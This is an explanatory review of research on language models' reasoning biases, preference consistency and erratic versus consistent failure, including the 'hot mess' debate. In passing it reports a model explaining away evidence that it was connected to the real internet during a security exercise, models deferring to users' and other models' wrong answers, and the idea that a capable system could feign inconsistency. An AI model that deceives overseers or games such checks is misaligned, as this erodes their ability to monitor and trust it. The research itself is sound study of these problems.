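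If a model saw a test during training, a problem called contamination, it may answer correctly from memory rather than by reasoning. Avena and colleagues checked for this by rewriting well-known probability paradoxes with the same mathematics but a different story. They gave both versions to eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their accuracy fell by over 20% on average on the rewritten versions.

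That figure is only a rough measure of memory. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle even when it was disguised, which would make the drop too small. An unfamiliar story may also be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to memory, which would make the drop too large.

The best example is a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping for the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep that a billionaire has lost. The host can't tell the sheep apart. Of the two doors the contestant didn't choose, he opens one that hides a sheep, picking at random if both do. The sheep turns out to be the ordinary one.

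Imagine 600 such games:

- In 200, the contestant has chosen the valuable sheep, so the host always reveals the ordinary one.
- In 200, the contestant has chosen the car, so the host reveals the ordinary sheep about 100 times.
- In 200, the contestant has chosen the ordinary sheep, so the host never reveals it.

The host therefore reveals the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and in 200 of them the contestant has already chosen the valuable one, so it is better to stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the standard Monty Hall problem. A person who had memorised that answer might make the same mistake, but most people have memorised fewer answers than a language model has.

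Average accuracy was 59% on a set of 20 counterintuitive problems, many of them disguised, compared with 96% on 50 ordinary textbook exercises. GPT-5.4 did best on the counterintuitive problems, scoring 84% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning helped most models on these problems, which differs from Kraishan's result. The likely reason is that a model can calculate and check the answers to probability problems, but not to most business vignettes.

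Reasoning gave no clear protection against bad advice. Accuracy fell by 11% when Avena and colleagues included a wrong answer in the question as the user's opinion, and by 7% when they added an argument they had written for the wrong answer. It fell by 34%, and every model was affected, when the argument came from another model that had been trying to answer correctly. If models are especially likely to accept each other's mistakes, having one model check another's work will catch fewer of them.

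Memorization does not explain all the progress since GPT-3. Jhang wrote new problems to test for base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. For example, suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Only 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or about 8%, are ill. People often give a much higher figure. All the models in Jhang's main experiment gave answers close to the right ones, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer.

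The models had probably been trained on many problems of this type, but they could not have memorized the answers to these. The way the problems were presented still affected the results. In a small follow-up with four problems written as prose, the answers from a version of Qwen3-8B were off by about 30 percentage points on average.

Jhang's evidence that anchoring has faded is weaker. The anchors were 1.5 times too high or too low, and the question described them as output from a random number generator. Qwen3-8B's estimates moved almost as far apart as the anchors, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved. But these were factual questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol had shown in a preliminary test that it could recall many of the answers. A model that can recall a mountain's height doesn't need an anchor, but an anchor might still affect its estimate of something that nobody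 knows.

### Can a model foresee its own change of mind?

Another way to avoid contamination is to test how a model's beliefs change, which doesn't require a right answer. Suppose someone thinks a bill has a 60% chance of passing, but expects to think 70% after an hour's reflection. They should already be at 70%, because whatever they expect to convince them should convince them now. They can still expect to change their mind. If they are equally likely to end at 40% or 80%, their expected belief is 60%, so 60% is the right place to start. A quantity that behaves like this is a martingale. For a belief, the condition is

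E(new belief − old belief | old belief) = 0

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. The models forecast real events, considered contested opinions from an internet forum, and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. GPT-4o read their reasoning and estimated how confident they were at each step. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

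change in belief = M × old belief + constant

For an ideal reasoner, M is zero. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low, so the model becomes more convinced of whatever it thought first. He et al. call this entrenchment. With M at 0.1, the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% widens by 6 points on average after one step.

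When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for scientific papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. In forecasting, combinations with M further from zero tended to be less accurate. When a model debated a copy of itself about a forecast, its beliefs showed no consistent drift.

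M misses some failures. A model that never changed its beliefs would score zero, and so would one that raised every belief by ten points, because the constant would absorb the change. The models tested are also old by now, and the results depend on GPT-4o's ratings of how confident they sound, although these agreed fairly well with the ratings of two human readers.

In a different setting, newer models erred in the opposite direction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models choose batches of experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets, showing them the results of each batch before they chose the next. In every dataset, the models changed their beliefs more than the new evidence justified, most of all after the first results.

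Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the test. If the judge misreads a belief of 60% as 70%, its next reading will probably be lower, even if the model's belief hasn't changed. Such errors make a perfectly rational model appear to overreact, but the models still overreacted after the correction. The same flaw would have lowered He and colleagues' scores, so it cannot explain why those scores were positive.

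Both results may be right, because the models in He and colleagues' experiment mostly reasoned without new facts, while the models that chose experiments kept receiving them. A model might become more confident in an opinion as it reasons if nothing contradicts it, but abandon the opinion too quickly when data arrive. According to research that Akke and colleagues cite, people also overreact to weak evidence, though they underreact to strong evidence. As with anchoring, predicting the error would require knowing the model's situation as well as the model.

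Greater capability seems to reduce some of these errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger and more capable models more closely follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The models it tested had not yet been through the later stages of training. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models roughly followed the theorem at the start of a strategic game but departed from it as the game went on. Short tests may therefore miss errors that appear in longer tasks.

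### How much disappears with repetition?

Qian and He (2026, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*) try to measure a model's irrationality as the difference between the value that perfectly rational answers would achieve and the value that the model's answers achieve. This is meant to separate bad reasoning from bad goals, since a model can have the right goal and still fail to reach it.

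On mathematics and programming problems, the score is the share of answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 on a set of competition mathematics problems, so it got 43% wrong. The score doesn't distinguish between missing knowledge, random slips and systematic misconceptions. For conversation, where no answer is simply correct, Qian and He use a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a substitute for a perfectly rational one, so any flaws in that model become part of the standard.

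In experiments with voting, researchers asked small models the same mathematics question repeatedly and took the most common answer. Increasing the number of votes from two to 32 cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 45% to 21% and Tülu-3-8B's from 33% to 18%. The errors that disappeared were ones the models made on some attempts but not others. Most of the remaining errors were probably on questions where the answer the model was most likely to give was wrong, so more votes would not correct them.

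### Do answers predict actions?

Most of these experiments test a model's stated judgments or choices, but a model working as an agent has to act. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models answer and what they do. For example, a model may correctly predict an opponent's next move but fail to respond to it. A model can also give good answers to moral dilemmas but behave destructively when it has to act on conflicting goals.

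Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to find its errors. When Akke and colleagues had models choose experiments, the models' stated beliefs matched their choices fairly well, and 92% of their reasoning mentioned exploring new possibilities. Yet they kept choosing experiments close to the ones they had already seen. Removing the earlier results from the prompt made them explore again. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intended to explore but were bad at it, so they would have given a sincere but misleading answer if asked about their strategy.

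Some of the models' errors don't match any known human bias. In one of the chemical datasets, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that attaches to a metal catalyst), with or without reasoning and tools. GPT-5.4 also chose too many aromatic amino acids, which were worse on average, when the prompt named the protein, TrpB. The researchers could find these errors only because they already had the results of every possible experiment, which a company using the same models to search for a new drug would not have.

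Vignettes can also make a model look safer than it is. In Kraishan's vignettes, none of the seven models, which included two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, showed signs of human-like confirmation bias. But in the security exercise that Anthropic described, Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 is not one of the models Kraishan tested, and this may not have been an honest mistake. Still, a developer who had relied on vignettes would have had no warning. A bias found in vignettes is worth checking for in real work, and the check is still worthwhile when vignettes show no bias.

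### Shared, peculiar and faded errors

The table sorts the main errors by how they compare with human ones. "Faded" means recent models rarely make the error in the usual tests, although they may still make it when the problem is presented differently.

| Group | Error | Evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with people | Anchoring | Kraishan found it in all seven models | Jhang found little in the newest models, on questions they could often answer from memory |
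| Shared with people | Becoming more convinced of a first opinion | He and colleagues found it in 51 of 54 combinations | Older models, with another model judging their confidence |
| Shared with people | Overreacting to new evidence | Akke and colleagues found it in five frontier models | Only in choosing chemical and biological experiments |
| Shared with people | Favouring the first option | Huang and colleagues found it in three models | Older models, and no human comparison |
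| Peculiar to models | Reversed framing effect | Kraishan found it in all seven models | Only five vignettes |
| Peculiar to models | Reversed hindsight bias | Jhang found it in three recent models | Small, and the models may have recognised the test |
| Peculiar to models | Giving a famous puzzle's answer to an altered version | Avena and colleagues found it in several models | People who have memorised the answer may do it too |
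| Peculiar to models | Avoiding the best ligand | Akke and colleagues found it in GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 | One dataset |
| Faded | Base-rate neglect | Jhang's models were close to the right answers on new problems | A small model did much worse when the problems were in prose |
| Faded | Conjunction fallacy | Jhang cites a study in which GPT-5 committed it in 19% of judgements and people in 59% | Reduced, but not gone |
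| Faded | Errors on famous probability puzzles | Avena and colleagues found almost perfect accuracy on nearly all of them | Accuracy fell by over 20% when the puzzles were in disguise |

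## Are the preferences of current models consistent?

A language model could judge probabilities badly and still have consistent preferences, or the reverse. Researchers test for consistency by having a model make hundreds or thousands of choices between two options and looking for contradictions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The more capable models contradicted themselves less often, which is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about optimisation. Whether this is good evidence for the argument depends on what the tests measure and whether the preferences affect what the models do.

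### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. Each prompt asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only the answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times, and put the outcomes in both orders because some models tend to pick a particular letter. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

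They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The researchers test the function on choices they left out of the fitting. If it predicts them well, the model is choosing as though it had a single ranking with some noise.

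### How many cycles would chance produce?

The simplest contradiction is a cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it chose at random within each pair, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers would be cycles, a rate of 25%. A model with a cycle rate of 20% would therefore have hardly any order in its preferences. A model that always picks the first option will also have a rate close to 25% if the options are shown in random order.

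A low rate of cycles isn't always impressive, though. A program that always chose the longer description would almost never produce a cycle. The rate also depends on the options, since a list full of easy comparisons, such as $10 against $500,000, will produce few cycles.

In the largest of the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of triples were cycles. This is far below chance, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so 1% would be about 207,000 cycles, and someone trying to exploit the model needs only one. However, most of the cycles probably involve outcomes that the model ranks almost equally, and it might not give up much to exchange those.

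### Do more capable models contradict themselves less?

Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's consistency with its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences with fewer cycles, and a single utility function predicted their choices better.

More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility. An expected utility maximiser's utility for a 50% chance of $100 should be halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing, and more capable models departed less from this rule. The same was true when models had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the probability-weighted average of their utilities for the individual candidates. These results are averages over many gambles, so models could still violate expected utility in particular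 cases, such as the Allais paradox.

Wang and colleagues used more realistic choices and newer models. Each model had to choose one of two tasks and then start it. In one experiment the tasks were questions, mostly from the website Quora, and in another they were professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. On the questions, more capable models tended to have lower cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward line.

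Some of this trend comes from models whose choices depend heavily on the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, favoured whichever of two professional tasks was listed first by odds of 257 to 1. Without these models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and the trend was no longer significant in a second test, based on ranks. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

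Reasoning seems to reduce this bias. On professional tasks, the average bias among models that answered without reasoning would lead a model with no preference between two tasks to choose the one in the favoured position 92% of the time. Among models that reasoned first, the figure was 64%.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias is how a model expresses indifference when it has to answer A or B. When undecided, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into ties, and made the utility functions fit better. Wang and colleagues prefer to count the cycles that position bias causes, because the choices are incoherent whatever the reason. A small payment could help show whether the model is indifferent, much as an extra dollar distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap in Thornley's examples. An indifferent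 model should take whichever option comes with the dollar, wherever it appears. If it still chooses by position, anyone who controls the order can make it lose money.

At least one kind of inconsistency may grow with capability. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely matched hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. People tend to discount this way too. More capable models matched the pattern more closely.

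Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent's plans inconsistent. For example, an agent might plan to wait an extra day for £110 but take £100 when the time comes. The experiment always included money now as one option, so it could not show whether any model would reverse its choice in this way.

### One ranking or several?

Some apparent preferences may come from how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether surveys that claim to measure a model's cultural values capture a stable property of the model, whether its agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make it represent a culture. The paper concluded that these surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

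Mazeika and colleagues varied how they put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The fitted utilities stayed much the same. Some individual choices may still have changed, because two rankings of 500 outcomes can be very similar overall even if they differ on many close comparisons.

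Contradictions can also remain when the wording and order stay fixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models sets of 50 items and asked about every pair. Depending on the set, the models had to choose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city was larger, or which isotope had the longer half-life.

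Suppose a model has one ranking and its answers vary only because of independent noise. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than chance would explain. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

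Such contradictions are systematic errors, since asking the same questions more often would not remove them. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has learned several consistent rankings from the many people who wrote its training data, and that each answer draws on one of them. The combined preferences can be circular, like the votes of Bales's three-member board. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking.

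Conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture for OLMo 3 7B contained the equivalent of almost five rankings of cities by population, where only one order is correct. Some models had just one ranking for some subjects. Gemma 4 31B had one for every subject except jokes, where it had about three. The models tested were all fairly small, so the largest models may behave differently.

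### Do decisions fit beliefs?

Consistent choices should also fit the chooser's beliefs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports that earlier studies of economic choices found models largely consistent, although context affected their answers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test using medical cases. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They worked out which costs for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals best explained each model's decisions.

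Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is *p*, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4*p*. A consistent agent will rule out the disease when *p* is below 12.5%, diagnose it when *p* is above 50%, and defer in between.

The table shows how often the models made the best decision according to three sets of costs.

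| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt gave an accurate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models described their own priorities inaccurately, so asking a model what it values is a poor way to predict its decisions. When the prompt included the probability that the model itself had given earlier, the models deferred less often and their consistency rose to between 85% and 100%. That probability came from the same medical evidence, so including it shouldn't have changed a consistent agent's decisions.

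A model's choices can also be consistent but bad. In some of the medical tests, models almost always deferred. This is consistent if they assign a very small penalty to deferring, but a model that refers almost every patient elsewhere is not much use. Objectionable values can be consistent too. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. A model with good values may also fail to act on them. Qian and He found that training a model towards a set of values reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

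### Are these preferences goals?

A model might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned a set of opinions, without trying to bring about the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people from a particular country.

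Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that did the work could have done better, because work written after an explicit appeal for effort beat ordinary work 76.8% of the time. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work was worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from a prompt that mentioned no sponsor.

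The models may have learned to work equally well for any acceptable purpose, as a professional translator would. It is also possible that they didn't believe the sponsor was real, but then the harmful causes should not have mattered either. Their preferences might still matter when they have more freedom to decide what to do.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that models' preferences affect their choices. Given a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, models were more likely to choose the short version if the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions when the honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and others in which preferences predicted models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.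 When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. So preferences have some influence on what models choose, but don't reliably predict what they will do.

### Will optimisation remove the remaining contradictions?

The fall in preference cycles fits Yudkowsky's prediction but does not confirm his explanation that inconsistencies disappear because they lead to worse outcomes. Training has probably never penalised a model for ranking a kayak above a horse, the horse above a carbon tax and the tax above the kayak. Preferences may instead have become more consistent because models understand the options better, or because training on human feedback favours one set of opinions. If so, models could be consistent even in rare decisions where training never penalised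 inconsistency, but there would be less reason to expect the remaining contradictions to disappear when they start to lead to worse outcomes.

There is still little evidence from agents that act repeatedly, and more would help. Abels and colleagues had models play repeated games, including one in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund and can profit from the others' contributions. They gave the models 24 sets of priorities and compared how the models played with how they answered 15 standard tests of preferences. The answers did not consistently predict how the models played, but a statistical description of a model's play in one game helped to predict its play in the others, so its behaviour had some stable tendencies.

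That description included the kinds of mistakes an agent makes as well as its preferences. An agent might look only one step ahead, repeat its last action or occasionally choose at random. Researchers who ignore these possibilities can mistake poor planning for a selfish goal.

Researchers could test the argument from exploitation more directly by giving an agent a budget and a long job, and letting other agents offer it trades. They could then measure how much it lost and whether it learned to refuse bad trades, as the traveller with circular preferences might. They could also check whether it kept to one ranking throughout the job. If Chawla and colleagues are right that a model can draw on several rankings, an agent might keep undoing its own work even if nobody tried to exploit it.

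## When capable models fail, are their failures consistent or erratic?

An AI agent could do harm by working steadily towards a goal nobody intended, or by acting in ways that serve no goal. In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that a popular fear about superintelligence assumes a single-minded machine. An example is a machine that covers the Earth with paperclip factories because its owner asked for more paperclips.

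Sohl-Dickstein doubted this assumption because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. Language models seemed no better to him. When one did something unexpected, the action was usually ill-considered, and a small change to the prompt might have led to a different one. The model was almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less consistently.

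### A survey of creatures, companies and models

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Another six ranked them by what he called coherence, meaning roughly how well one fixed goal explains what an entity does. This is a looser idea than obeying the axioms of expected utility theory. He didn't tell anyone his hypothesis, he shuffled the lists, and he asked each person to rank the entries by only one of the two qualities.

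Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. The models were also ranked as much less consistent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since extra intelligence lasts in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce.

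The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about consistency, so they may have been answering different questions. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and pointed out that a crow might seem less consistent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons. His instructions also combined two separate ideas, whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. A person can pursue many goals, such as having a career and raising children, without undermining any of them.

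The way people choose examples could produce the same pattern. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither will probably stay obscure. A list of famous organisations may therefore show a trade-off between the two qualities even if there is none among organisations in general.

The pseudonymous writer gwern made a more damaging objection, which applies even if the survey is right. People are less consistent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas with bleach and soap, often without noticing. A strong agent can therefore destroy a weaker one without being more consistent. To draw a reassuring conclusion, Sohl-Dickstein would have to show that inconsistency grows fast enough to cancel the growth in power, and that existing estimates of AI's power don't already account for that inconsistency.

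Sohl-Dickstein had recognized part of this problem when he suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies consistently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it has an effectiveness of 9, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies only half has an effectiveness of 50. The second agent is less consistent, but it is more dangerous if it is working against you.

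The US Congress ranked among the least consistent organisations in the survey. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, argues that if Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still find it useful to gather resources and keep its power. The summary also disputes Sohl-Dickstein's claim that inconsistency would be obvious at every stage of development, because a very clever and single-minded system could pretend to be inconsistent.

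### Splitting error into bias and variance

In 2026, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced opinions about consistency with measurements of language models. Hägele and colleagues used a standard equation from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

For a numerical estimate, bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance between each answer and that average. The program that answered 90 or 110 at random when estimating a value of 100 had only variance, while the one that always answered 110 had only bias.

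Statisticians usually apply the equation to many models that they have trained in slightly different ways. Hägele and colleagues applied it to one finished model that answers the same question many times. They then defined

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals cover all the questions in a set. At 0%, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 100%, its answers are right on average and all its error comes from variation between attempts.

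The measure describes the mixture of errors and not how many there are, as these two invented models show:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

Model B has less bias and less variance than model A, and a fifth of the total error. Its error-incoherence is still four times as high, because its bias is so small that variance makes up most of its error.

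By this definition, the error-incoherence on a single pass/fail test equals the model's pass rate, so a rare failure counts as mostly erratic and a frequent one as mostly consistent. If a model writes a program 30 times and 27 attempts pass the test, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If only three attempts pass, the error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is still 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 10%.

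### What the researchers tested

Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025. Their main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used four kinds of task with existing language models or networks of their own:

- Multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.
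- Programming problems came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 real faults in software and automatic tests check the result.
- Safety questions asked models about such things as being switched off or having their training objectives changed.
- An artificial task required small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On the multiple-choice tests, Claude and the OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so they could express uncertainty instead of picking one at random.

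For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the sample questions at the start of the prompt, asking each question three times with each of ten sets of samples. If a model always answered B after one set and C after another, the difference would count as variance, even though anyone who knew which set the model had seen could predict its answer. Some of the variance may therefore come from systematic errors that depend on the prompt, such as anchoring.

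### Longer attempts fail more erratically

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how much reasoning a model used on average, then calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, on the programming problems, with the number of actions the agent took. Qwen3 models of different sizes showed almost the same increase on GPQA, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. In the accompanying blog post, the researchers call this their most robust finding.

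One LessWrong commenter thought the result was trivial, because harder tasks need longer reasoning and cause more mistakes. Models did get more of the long-reasoning questions wrong. But error-incoherence is a share of the error, so more mistakes don't automatically increase it, and on a single pass-or-fail test they reduce it.

The researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, so the longer attempts were not simply the unsuccessful ones. The same was true of software problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

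*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make almost any option look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out. Which explanation is right matters less to someone who only wants to know when a model's answers will be unreliable, since long attempts would be a warning sign either way.

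The evidence suggests that shortening models' reasoning won't make them more reliable. On GPQA, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause erratic failure by itself. A model may instead write more because it is confused or keeps reconsidering a close decision.

Some of the safety results are harder to interpret. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data, so it isn't typical. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, the meaning of the answers usually varied more when the reasoning was longer. They couldn't calculate bias for these answers because there was no single right answer to compare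 them with.

### Why errors might build up

Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the increase, but they suggest two reasons to expect erratic failure. First, a language model produces text or actions one step at a time, with each step affecting the next, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible systems that work this way always pursue one fixed goal. Second, small variations tend to accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them.

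It proves little that only a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems pursue a goal reliably. A critic of the paper quoted a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that systems able to write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet developers have built them. Training doesn't choose systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the critic, and said his point was that developers have to work for every property they want. Those properties include both having the right goal and pursuing a goal reliably, so we can't infer from his argument which one developers will achieve first.

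The accumulation of random errors is a better reason to expect erratic failure, but bias accumulates too. A robot that is meant to walk in a straight line might stray sideways at each step by a random amount with a variance of 1, and also drift 0.1 to the left. After 100 steps, the random part has a variance of 100. The drift has carried the robot 10 units to the left, so the squared bias is also 100. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000. In this simple example, a constant drift eventually dominates, however small. Accumulation favours erratic failure only if a model's consistent errors are absent, cancel each other or get corrected.

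### Bigger models gave mixed results

The relation between error-incoherence and model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, which they estimated from the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning. Among Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the trend as noisy.

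Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Variance's share of the error grew most clearly with model size in the artificial task. The researchers trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to copy the steps of a program moving downhill on a four-dimensional surface. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

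These networks were deterministic, so a network followed the same path every time from a given starting point, and the variance was between starting points. Someone who had the network could predict each miss by running it. The experiment shows that larger networks missed the target in more varied directions, but it doesn't show that their behaviour was unpredictable. The networks were also thousands of times smaller than ordinary language models.

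In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted in February 2026, LessWrong user RobertM accused the researchers of emphasising the results that suited their theory. The paper's summary says that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence fell as Gemma models got larger on four of five groups of questions, and rose only slightly on the hardest group. He thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.

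Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the paper's three settings showed a strong positive relation between intelligence and inconsistency. But one was the artificial task and the other was his 2023 survey, which the paper reports again. Only the third setting measured existing language models, and its results were mixed. His narrower conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less erratic, is fair. The revised blog post likewise calls the relationship "inconsistent".

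### The argument over "incoherence"

The original paper used "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance, and the conference version of its abstract still does. RobertM's main objection was that readers would take the word to mean something much broader. He imagined a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, so by the paper's definition it is highly incoherent, even though it almost never fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

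A member of the paper's team replied in the comments that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had studied. The team member distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written in much more of a hurry.

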